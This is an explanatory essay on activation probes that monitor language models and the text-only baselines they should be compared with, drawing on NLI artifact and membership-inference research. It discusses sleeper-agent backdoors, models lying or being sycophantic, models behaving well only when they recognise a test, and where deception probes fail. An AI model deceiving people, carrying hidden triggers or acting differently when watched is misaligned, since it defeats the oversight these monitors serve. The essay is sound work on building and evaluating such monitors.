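# Which text-only baselines an activation-based monitor should have to beat

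## What activation monitors and text-only baselines are

An activation monitor is a detector that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it reads or writes text. It outputs a score for some property of the text or of the model's behaviour, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack or whether the model's answer is a lie. A text-only baseline is a detector for the same property that uses only the text, without the model's activations or output probabilities. Researchers train these baselines to measure how much of a monitor's success they could achieve without looking inside the model.

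People usually monitor activations because the text may not show everything. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a software library for running monitors on live models, opens by claiming that activations "encode properties of the computation that are not visible in the output text". That may be true in general, but a particular monitor on a particular test may still detect only what is visible in the text, which is why comparing it with text-only baselines matters.

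### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever that token occurs, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts each token's vector according to the tokens before it, so the vector for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". A layer's output vectors, one per token, are called its activations (or hidden states). The model already computes them to predict the next token, so recording them takes very little extra computation, which is much of their practical appeal.

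### How a probe works

The commonest activation monitor is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the procedure for probes that catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They start from prompts with labels, attack or harmless. They run each prompt through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and save one vector per token from a single layer near the middle of the stack. A prompt of *n* tokens gives *n* vectors, and since prompts differ in length, something has to turn those vectors into one number. The simplest way is to average them into a single vector *x* and compute

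score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *w* holds one weight for each number in the vector and *b* is a constant. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and one can treat the result as the probability that the prompt is an attack. Training consists of finding the *w* and *b* whose probabilities agree best with the labels. This is logistic regression, a statistical method much older than language models.

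To use the probe on a new prompt, the system computes the same probability and compares it with a threshold. If the probability is above the threshold, the system blocks the prompt or passes it on for a closer look. The right threshold depends on which kind of mistake is worse. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on prompts held out of training.

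Logistic regression can fit its training labels by accident when each example has more numbers than there are examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had 784 examples with 2,048 activation values each, so it first compressed the activations to the 16 directions along which they varied most.

The step from many tokens to one number is called pooling, and the choice of method can change whether a prompt is flagged. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tried four methods: the average, the maximum, the last token alone, and a weighted average. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a ten-token harmful request, and the probe's weights give each of those ten tokens a score of +5 and each of the other 990 a score of −1. The average is (50 − 990)/1,000, or −0.94, so the prompt passes as harmless.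 If the monitor uses the maximum instead, the prompt scores +5 and is flagged.

Kramár and colleagues ran into a very similar problem. Their averaging linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts full of code. A linear probe that scored each prompt by the highest value of a running average over its tokens missed only 2% of the long attacks. But it also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts, up from 0.5%, presumably because a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens has many chances to produce a stray high score. The more elaborate probe they settled on takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) have to score a reply while the model is still writing it. Their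 training also uses a sliding-window average, so that one odd token cannot get a whole reply flagged.

### What the monitors are for

The most developed practical use of activation monitors is screening for harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its safety report on the model released in September, describes a two-stage defence against cyber misuse. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as cyber-related. A separate language model then assesses the conversation, and its output and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, from June, describes the same arrangement. Google has also put probes against cyberattacks into Gemini, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues, whose best probes performed nearly as well as language-model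 classifiers with a small fraction of the compute.

Detecting deception is a more ambitious use. In an early attempt, Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger in the prompt sets off bad behaviour. Its researchers trained linear probes on small, generic datasets that required no special knowledge of the sleeper agents, then used the probes to separate safe prompts from those that would set off the bad behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained honesty probes on MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model a neutral question and then pressures it to answer falsely. They kept only the questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that a false answer under pressure would not simply be a mistake. Using activations is most appealing for detecting deception because a competent lie and an honest answer can look the same in text.

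Researchers also use probes to predict wrong answers, including confabulations, which are answers the model has made up. They also use activations to look for evaluation awareness, or signs that a model has recognized it is being tested. Developers want to detect this because a model that behaves well only when tested would still pass the test. For Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted twin Mythos 5, Anthropic monitored activations for awareness of evaluation or grading that the model did not put into words. Even then, a text-only baseline has text to use, because whatever revealed the test was presumably somewhere in the prompt.

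### A classifier that counts words

The simplest serious text-only baseline is a TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency) classifier. TF-IDF gives each word in a text a value equal to the number of times it occurs there, scaled down if the word appears in many texts in the collection. In one standard version, the scaling factor is ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.

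| Prompt | Label | Words with a value above zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| write malware to steal passwords | harmful | malware 1.39, steal 0.69, passwords 0.69 |
| write code to steal cookies | harmful | code 0.29, steal 0.69, cookies 1.39 |
| write code to sort names | harmless | code 0.29, sort 1.39, names 1.39 |
| write code to store passwords | harmless | code 0.29, store 1.39, passwords 0.69 |

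"Write" and "to" occur in all four prompts, so their factor is the logarithm of 1, which is zero, and they have no effect. "Steal" occurs in two of the four, so its factor is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Logistic regression on these values gives "steal" a positive weight because it appears in both harmful prompts and neither harmless one. "Passwords" appears in one harmful prompt and one harmless prompt, so it gets a weight near zero.

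The classifier will now flag "did a raccoon steal my lunch", and it has no basis for judging "get into my neighbour's email", where every word is new to it. It doesn't take into account what the user is asking for. If it still does well on a large test set, the labels must be closely tied to vocabulary. *Forgotten Words* (2026), on detecting dementia from transcripts of Filipino and English speech, uses the method to check for this. A strong score suggests that the surface of the text is enough to recover the label, and a weak score suggests that a classifier needs context.

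Researchers usually give the word counter more than single words to count. The baseline in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also counts pairs of neighbouring words, and drops any word or pair that occurs in only one question or in more than 95% of questions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also uses single words and pairs, up to 10,000 in total.

The word counter is the same kind of classifier as the linear probe. Both multiply a list of numbers by a list of weights, add a constant, and apply the logistic function, and both learn the weights from the same labels. Word counting also has a counterpart to the probe's pooling, since it sums over the text, with each word adding 1 to its own slot and 0 to every other. The two classifiers differ in that "steal" adds the same numbers to the word count in every sentence, while its activation after a few layers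 depends on the text before it.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) separates these two cases in an experiment on sorting short descriptions by emotion, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. TF-IDF with logistic regression was right 54.6% of the time. A probe on the token vectors before the first layer, which carry no context yet, was right 54.5% of the time, and a probe on the eleventh layer was right 63.6% of the time. The model's starting vectors therefore did no better than word counts, and the additional nine points came from the processing in the layers.

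### Two ways to score a detector

Plain accuracy depends on the threshold and on how common positive cases are, so most comparisons of monitors use other measures. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

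*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports a case where activations clearly win on this measure. In classifying sentiment (positive or negative), an activation-based method scored 0.97 and the word counter 0.83. The paper attributes the gap to sarcasm and phrases such as "not bad", which word counts miss. But a counter of word pairs can count "not bad", so sarcasm and longer-range negation probably account for more of the gap. The word counter's score also depends on how many labelled examples it gets. On toxic language, it scored 0.90 with about 5,000 examples and 0.84 with 500.

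AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a monitor in use has only one. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an operator cares about. It is the share of positive cases the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag a fixed share of the negative cases, often 1%. Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different recall. Suppose there are 100 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, and a detector scores 90 of the harmful prompts above every harmless one and the other ten below them all. Its AUROC is 0.90, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 90%. A second detector scores every harmful prompt above 900 of the harmless ones and below the remaining 100. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 0%, because it can flag only ten harmless prompts and 100 of them score higher than any harmful one.

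Real differences are less extreme, but they are in the same direction. When Tyagi and Heimersheim doubled a small set of real positive examples by adding ones written by a language model, their best spam probes gained an average of 0.026 in AUROC and 0.104 in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Operators work at even stricter rates. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system, which uses a probe as its first stage, flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

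### When the word counter comes close

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats a probe's accuracy as evidence of information inside the model only if it is higher than both the accuracy of a text classifier on the question and the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. Only the margin over the stronger of these two baselines counts.

That margin can be small. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares activation probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with a TF-IDF classifier, which uses weighted word counts from the model's responses. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 0.88 and 0.84, 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe. The paper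 acknowledges that the Gemma probe may be relying partly on surface wording, and takes the wider gap for Llama as a sign of information that the text does not contain. The second inference is premature, because the comparison shows only what word counts miss, and a stronger text-only baseline might have closed the gap using the same responses.

Suppose a word counter scores 0.95 on a deception test and the probe scores 0.96. The probe is an excellent detector by ordinary standards, and it may well be worth running. But the word counter scores nearly as well without understanding what the text describes, so the test gives little evidence that reading the activations adds anything.

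## What partial-input baselines showed in language research

Researchers in natural language processing ran into this problem before those working on activation monitors did. Around 2018, several groups found that classifiers could do well on tests of language understanding after reading only part of each question. These classifiers were partial-input baselines, which get only a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label. When such a baseline scores well, something in that part usually reveals the label.

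### Guessing the label from half the input

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). One of the most widely used datasets for the task is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus of 2015, with about 570,000 labelled pairs. Its makers took photo captions as premises and asked crowd workers to write three hypotheses for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example in which the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The three hypotheses written for it run roughly as follows:

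| Label | Hypothesis |
| --- | --- |
| Entailment | The loading dock has at least three people on it. |
| Neutral | The woman sells the sticks to support her family. |
| Contradiction | The woman is not accepting any money for the sticks. |

Without the caption, nobody could know how many people were on the dock or whether the woman took money. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis should therefore be right about a third of the time. Gururangan and colleagues trained one using fastText, an off-the-shelf program that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from fiction, letters and telephone calls, it scored 53.9% on one test set and 52.3% on the other. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

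In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same experiment on ten datasets, with a neural network in place of the word counter. The network scored 69.0% on SNLI, only two points more than fastText, so counting words had already captured most of the label information in the hypotheses. On six of the ten datasets, the network scored higher than always giving the most common label would. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that read both sentences. On the other four datasets it gave the most common label every time. Poliak and colleagues recommend publishing a hypothesis-only score with each new dataset, because the score for always giving the most common label can make a task look much harder than it is.

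### How the labels leaked

The clues in SNLI came from how crowd workers wrote its sentences. They had to produce the same three kinds of sentence repeatedly, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest that they used shortcuts to work quickly. To write something definitely true, they made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". To write something that might be true, they added a detail that the caption could not confirm, often a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". To write something false, they negated the caption or said that someone was sleeping, since a sleeping person is not doing whatever the caption describes. Mentions of cats also signaled contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "Nobody", all in contradictions, and found that 88% of the uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions.

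SNLI's instructions probably made this worse. They included a worked example about two dogs running through a field. The sample true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and the sample possible sentence had puppies running to catch a stick. Researchers later found "animal", "outdoors" and phrases of purpose among the features that predicted those labels.

Length was another clue. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

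No single word identified many of the contradictions. Even "sleeping" appeared in only 3.2% of them, so the classifier had to combine many weak clues. This also makes artifacts hard to spot by eye, because each pair can be correct on its own and the pattern appears only across thousands of pairs. Deleting the examples that contain a telltale word may not help, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign that a pair is not a contradiction.

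Poliak and colleagues found a different clue in a dataset that a program had built by swapping single words. The swaps often produced nonsense, such as "That is the way the system creations", and the nonsensical sentences were usually labeled "not entailed". The classifier seems to have learned to recognize bad grammar. In a sample of its correct answers, 88% of the sentences labeled "entailed" were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labeled "not entailed".

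Some of what these baselines learn is legitimate knowledge. In the dataset where the hypothesis-only network beat the best published system, many hypotheses are about whether a participant in an event was aware, sentient or changed. The network correctly judged "Experts were sentient" to be true and "The campaign was sentient" to be false. A person could do the same without the premise. So a high score from a partial-input baseline shows that the missing part was often unnecessary, but finding out whether that is a fault in the data takes further analysis.

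Language models seem to leave more telltale wording in test data than crowd workers do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results using BERT, a small language model from 2018. The classifiers were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% on the human-written sentences. A simpler classifier that could look for only ten words got more than 60% on each of the three machine-written datasets. GPT-4 often contradicted captions with the phrase "swimming in a pool", which occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set built from its sentences, a set of about 134,000 pairs. This matters for activation monitors because researchers sometimes train them on examples that language models wrote, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did with their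 extra spam messages.

### A baseline that fails does not clear the dataset

It is tempting to run the argument in reverse and call a dataset sound once a partial-input baseline has failed on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets to show why that does not follow. In one of them they put a meaningless code word in the premise of each SNLI pair and another in the hypothesis, so that the combination spells out the label:

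| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so a classifier that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis learns nothing from it. A classifier that sees both can memorize the nine combinations and score 100% without understanding either sentence. If the dataset contains only code words, both partial-input baselines score at chance and the dataset looks clean.

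Real data contains milder versions of this. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses use only words that also appear in their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect this overlap. Feng and colleagues looked for such clues by giving a BERT classifier the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only classifier's errors. With the full premise, accuracy was 88.3%.

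In one example from Feng and colleagues, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in the training captions who look at a camera are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because they think one noun would be useless to a person. Another of their examples makes me less sure that every such case is an artifact.

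The hypothesis "A boy is playing with toys" is paired with the word "train", and a person guessing would also take "train" as a hint that the boy had a toy. Part of the 4.5-point gain may therefore be ordinary inference from a little context.

The SWAG dataset shows the same problem on a larger scale. Models have to pick which of several sentences best continues a description, and SWAG's makers chose the wrong answers so that a set of simple classifiers could not tell them from the right one. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) report in *HellaSwag* that BERT, released soon afterwards, reached nearly human accuracy. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the filtering made SWAG just hard enough to defeat the classifiers used to filter it, so a stronger classifier could still find shortcuts.

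### A baseline that succeeds does not show what the full model does

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model uses a shortcut because one exists, and Gururangan and colleagues came close to making it. They divided the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three systems that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such systems "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The drop suggests some reliance. But the hypothesis-only classifier got every hard pair wrong by definition, so a system that gets 72.7% of them right must be using something else, which could be the premise or subtler clues in the hypothesis.

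Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI. It scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They then picked test pairs that either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a word-counting classifier had labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis unchanged.

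For example, one hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a green field, so the hypothesis is a contradiction. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is an entailment. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times, so it would get the edited pair wrong whenever it got the original right.

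Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI pairs, 50 for each possible change of label. One of them did the editing and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. RoBERTa, with no further training, labelled about 73% of the edited pairs correctly. The researchers also edited 300 examples of a related task, in which a further sentence makes an uncertain hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa labelled about 75% of those correctly, where guessing would score 50%. A word-counting classifier that read all the sentences labelled only 16% of the SNLI pairs and 24.3% of the other examples correctly. Those scores are below chance partly because the researchers had selected examples that simple classifiers got right before the edits.

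So RoBERTa did use the premise, even though its training data would have let it learn to label many pairs correctly without one. The artifacts still influenced its predictions. Accuracy on the edited SNLI pairs was well below the 91% on the ordinary test set, and only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger overlook that case when they say accuracy was consistently above 70%, but their main conclusion still holds. A high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, and finding out whether it does takes a different experiment.

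### Classifiers that beat attacks on a model without seeing it

Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, is a closer precedent for activation monitors. People use it, for example, to look for copyrighted books or leaked test questions. Most methods, which researchers call attacks, assume that a model gives higher probabilities to text it was trained on. The Min-K% attack, for example, averages the model's log probabilities for the least likely tokens in a text. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data.

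Testing an attack requires texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Developers rarely publish their training data, so *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Min-K%, also introduced WikiMIA, a test set that uses dates to separate the two groups. Its members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members from pages about events in 2023 or later. A model that finished training between those dates cannot have seen the later pages. But the two groups also describe different years, so anyone can tell them apart by reading them.

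Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a classifier on the words in the texts, with no access to any model under attack. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. Even a rule that only checked whether the latest date in a text was before 2023 identified 52.3%.

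Das and colleagues beat the best reported attack on all eight datasets they examined, including some whose makers had tried to remove such differences. In four of them, the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate was as follows:

| Test set | Clue for the blind classifier | Best attack | Blind classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Gutenberg books | Formatting of the preface, such as links ending in .htm or .html | 18.8% | 55.1% |
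| Image captions (LAION-MI) | Characters that a translation program rarely or never produces | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Physics and computing papers, all earlier months against one | Years in the citations | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| The same kind of papers, one month against the next | Changes in vocabulary | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last margin is too small to mean much, and the comparisons were somewhat uneven overall because the blind classifiers mostly learned from labelled members and non-members of the same test set, whereas an attack such as Min-K% has no such training. The blind classifiers' better results show that these test sets cannot establish that an attack detects membership, although the attacks may still detect it.

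*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) independently found the same flaw. A word-counting classifier had an AUROC of 0.988 on short WikiMIA excerpts and 0.994 on longer ones, and the most useful words were years. As a check, they also tested the classifier on the Pile, a large public training set. Its makers split off a test portion at random, so members and non-members should not differ in wording. The classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55 there on seven kinds of text. On a lightly cleaned version of that split, eleven attacks scored between about 0.47 and 0.54. Much of the attacks' apparent success on WikiMIA had probably come from the dates.

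*Leak It* (Maricato, August 2026) repeated the comparison and got 0.970 for word counts on WikiMIA and 0.646 on MIMIR, the cleaned version of the Pile split. The second score is suspiciously high for a random split, probably because the cleaning removes non-members that overlap heavily with training texts. Meeus and colleagues had already found that light cleaning raised the word counter's score on computer code from 0.51 to 0.68, and that stricter cleaning raised it to 0.86. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. If a rare document and its near-copy both land in the training portion, the cleaning keeps only one. If both land in the test portion, both stay, because the cleaning compares test documents only with training documents. The two portions then no longer have the same mix of texts.

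Wang and colleagues avoid this by using a model saved partway through training. The texts it has already been trained on are the members, and the texts still to come in the shuffled order are the non-members. Blind classifiers scored 0.49 to 0.51 on this split of the Pile, as did six published attacks on models of five sizes. Researchers building more recent benchmarks treat the problem as established. For example, *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026) compares fifteen attacks and is described in its subtitle as "confounder-controlled".

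Models can still keep traces of their training data. When researchers planted made-up sequences in a model's training data and repeated each one 1,000 times, the best attack tried by Meeus and colleagues scored 0.70, against 0.54 for word counts. Maricato found that attacks based on sampling a model's output added nothing significant to word counts on MIMIR overall; the strongest raised the AUROC by 0.009, with a confidence interval that included zero. But an average over all documents can hide a real effect in some of them. When Maricato gave a model the text leading up to an email address or telephone number in 500 training documents, the model reproduced the exact address or number in 83 cases, and did not do so after unrelated text. A few of these addresses and numbers might be guessable from a name earlier in the document, but a classifier that only sorts texts into members and non-members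 could not have produced any of them.

Two membership detectors that read activations show how easily the same flaw can occur in work on monitors. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, trained a linear probe for membership and reported that it beat six other methods on WikiMIA. All six used a language model's probabilities, and none was a text-only classifier. They trained the probe on texts assigned to the two groups at random, so it could not learn from dates during training. But the test still compared old events with new ones, and a model may well process familiar events differently whether or not it has read a particular page. Meeus and colleagues later measured the probe at 0.48 on the planted sequences, no better than chance, though the probe may not have transferred to them because they are such odd text.

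*Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2025) removed the difference in dates between members and non-members but introduced another difference. Its non-members are news articles that a program translated into French and back, altered word by word, or rephrased, while its members are unaltered. Its detector picks out neurons that respond more to one group than to the other, and it reached an AUROC of 0.997. The paper compared it with nine other methods, all of which use a language model. A text-only classifier that recognized machine-altered prose might have done just as well, so without that baseline the score is weak evidence that the detector picks up memory.

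### What carries over to activation monitors

As in language research, a baseline's success on a test of activation-based monitors is a reason to doubt what the test measures. Both of the method's limits also apply, but their effects differ because a partial-input baseline lacks part of the input, while a text-only baseline lacks the model's activations.

A hypothesis-only classifier is not given the premise, so a good score calls for an explanation. A text-only baseline may receive all the text that the monitored model received and lack only the model's computation. A good score may then not reflect a flaw in the dataset. For example, a request for malware is harmful because of what it asks for, and even a baseline that only counts short word sequences can detect much of that. Membership in the training data, however, is a fact about the model's history, and the text should not reveal it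 on a properly random split.

This difference also makes a failed baseline harder to interpret. A model's activations follow from the text and the model's weights, so a powerful enough text-only classifier could in principle recover whatever a probe reads from them. When a probe beats a word counter, as the sycophancy probes did, the word counter may just be weak. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats beating its two baselines as sufficient evidence of information inside the model. That rule is too generous, because SWAG showed that beating one set of simple classifiers does not rule out a better one. The paper does strengthen its word counter with features such as question length, the number of capitalized words and whether the question mentions a year, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

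A tie between a probe and a word counter should be interpreted as cautiously as a high hypothesis-only score. The probe may still be responding to something other than words, just as RoBERTa used premises that it often didn't need. A test similar to Srikanth and Rudinger's edits could keep the wording fixed and change the property that the monitor should detect, or change the wording and keep the property.

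Some text-only baselines lack both the model's activations and part of the text, so a probe's advantage over them could come from either. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will decide to intervene, and compares them with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the prompt. The probes do only slightly better than the classifier before the model writes out its reasoning, but much better afterwards. The paper interprets this as a sign that information about the decision builds up during reasoning. That is plausible, but the classifier wasn't given the reasoning text. That text may state the decision plainly, and a TF-IDF classifier with access to it could then close much of the gap.

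## Deciding what the monitor claims and what the baseline may read

Whether the prompt was the right text for the *Why2Speak* baseline depends on what the probe was supposed to show. A prompt-only baseline suits the claim that a model reaches its decision while reasoning, but not the claim that activations reveal something the text does not. Researchers therefore have to decide what they are claiming before they choose what the baseline reads. They make at least four claims for activation monitors, sometimes in the same paper.

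| Claim | Comparison it requires | Text the baseline may read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor is about as accurate as a text classifier and cheaper | The classifier it would replace, and a very cheap one such as a word counter, with running costs for all of them | Whatever the operator could show a text classifier in real use |
| It catches cases that text classifiers miss | A second text classifier, given the same chance to catch what the first one missed | Whatever the operator could show a text classifier in real use |
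| It reads something that only this model's internals make available | Strong text classifiers, and other models' activations on the same text | Everything the model had read or written by the last token the probe uses |
| It reads a specific inner state, such as intent to deceive | The same strong baselines, and test cases where that state comes apart from whatever usually accompanies it | Everything up to the probe's last token, including any instruction to deceive |

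### What each claim commits the monitor to

The most modest claim is that the monitor saves computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes reach a mean AUROC above 0.91 on realistic datasets unlike the training data, which is comparable to medium-sized language models reading the text, with far less computation. If the claim is only about computation, a probe can be slightly less accurate than the language model and still be worth running. The saving assumes that the monitored model is already running, so that its activations take no extra computation. A word counter needs even less computation than a probe, so a probe that matches a language model has no advantage if a word counter matches that model too.

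Catching what text classifiers miss is a stronger claim, but a monitor can easily meet it by accident. Any two imperfect detectors make different mistakes, so even a second word counter would catch some of what the first one missed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) controls for this. It trains probes on the internal states of safety classifiers to predict when their verdicts are wrong, and puts a word counter (a TF-IDF classifier) through the same procedure on the same text. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the safety classifiers had missed, while the word counter caught between 7% and 56%. The probe was ahead by at least 21.6 percentage points in all six combinations of classifier and dataset. This is good evidence that the probes catch more than word counting does, though a second safety classifier might have caught many of the same items.

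A claim that the monitor needs this particular model's internals calls for a different baseline, one that uses another model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing a model for privileged access by checking whether it reports on itself better than another model with the same external information does. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Probes on the model's own activations had no general advantage over probes on other models' activations. They did have an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, but none in mathematics.

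In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a model given a question with a hint would have answered differently without the hint. Some monitors read the model's internal states from the original conversation. Others read the same model's states from a paraphrase, from the same words packed into a single message, or from the same conversation with an extra system prompt, but still had to predict what happened in the original. Across four models, monitors with the original states scored 0.96 to 0.98 AUROC, and those with the repackaged conversation scored 0.95 to 0.97. On average, the original states improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best substitute, so these monitors mostly relied on something the model could compute again from the text.

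The most ambitious claim for a monitor is that it detects a particular inner state. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) claims that probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions capture the intent to deceive rather than superficial content. But such a probe may instead have learned to recognize the instruction, the falsehood or the tone. *Position* (2026) tested deception probes on sarcasm, on games that ask for only wrong answers, and on requests to recite or translate someone else's lie. The probes often fired, although nobody was being deceived.

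*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a controlled game to show that two properties a probe might learn can be indistinguishable in its training data. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a "truth probe" trained on ally conversations could be learning either. When Jayabahu trained a Gemma model to play the game and tested such a probe on rival conversations, the probe scored 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the low score did not mean that the model had hidden the truth.

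A text-only baseline cannot settle a dispute about what the label means. That requires test cases where the candidate meanings imply different labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) builds some in which the true statement is the less likely one, or contradicts the model's assigned persona or its instructions. Even then, someone has to know which examples contain the inner state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) asks whether a model told to play a deceptive character has deceptive intent or is just following instructions in a fictional context.

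*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by claiming only to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. It separates contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript, from introspective ones, which nobody could identify without knowing more about the model. A capable text classifier can in principle catch every contextual falsehood, so only the introspective ones could show that a monitor has access to information that isn't in the text.

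### Why "information not in the text" needs care

A model's activations follow from its weights and the tokens, including the tokens it has written itself. What a monitor gains by reading the activations therefore usually cannot be information that is literally absent from the text.

Information theory makes this precise. The Shannon information *I*(*X*; *Y*) between a text *X* and a label *Y* is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label, in bits, for an ideal reader who sees the text. The data-processing inequality holds that no computation on the text can increase it. If *A* stands for the activations, then

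*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this to probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They also assumed that every text produces different activations, which would make it possible to work back from the activations to the text, so the two must carry the same information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved this assumption for the usual kind of language model in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that, with probability 1, different prompts give different activations at the last token. The exceptions are contrived cases, such as two tokens with identical starting vectors, and models whose numbers have been deliberately rounded. They also wrote a program that recovers the exact prompt from a layer's activations by trying possible tokens one position at a time until the activations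 match.

So the full set of activations contains the same amount of Shannon information about the label as the text. A probe that averages the activations, or reads only some of them, may get less.

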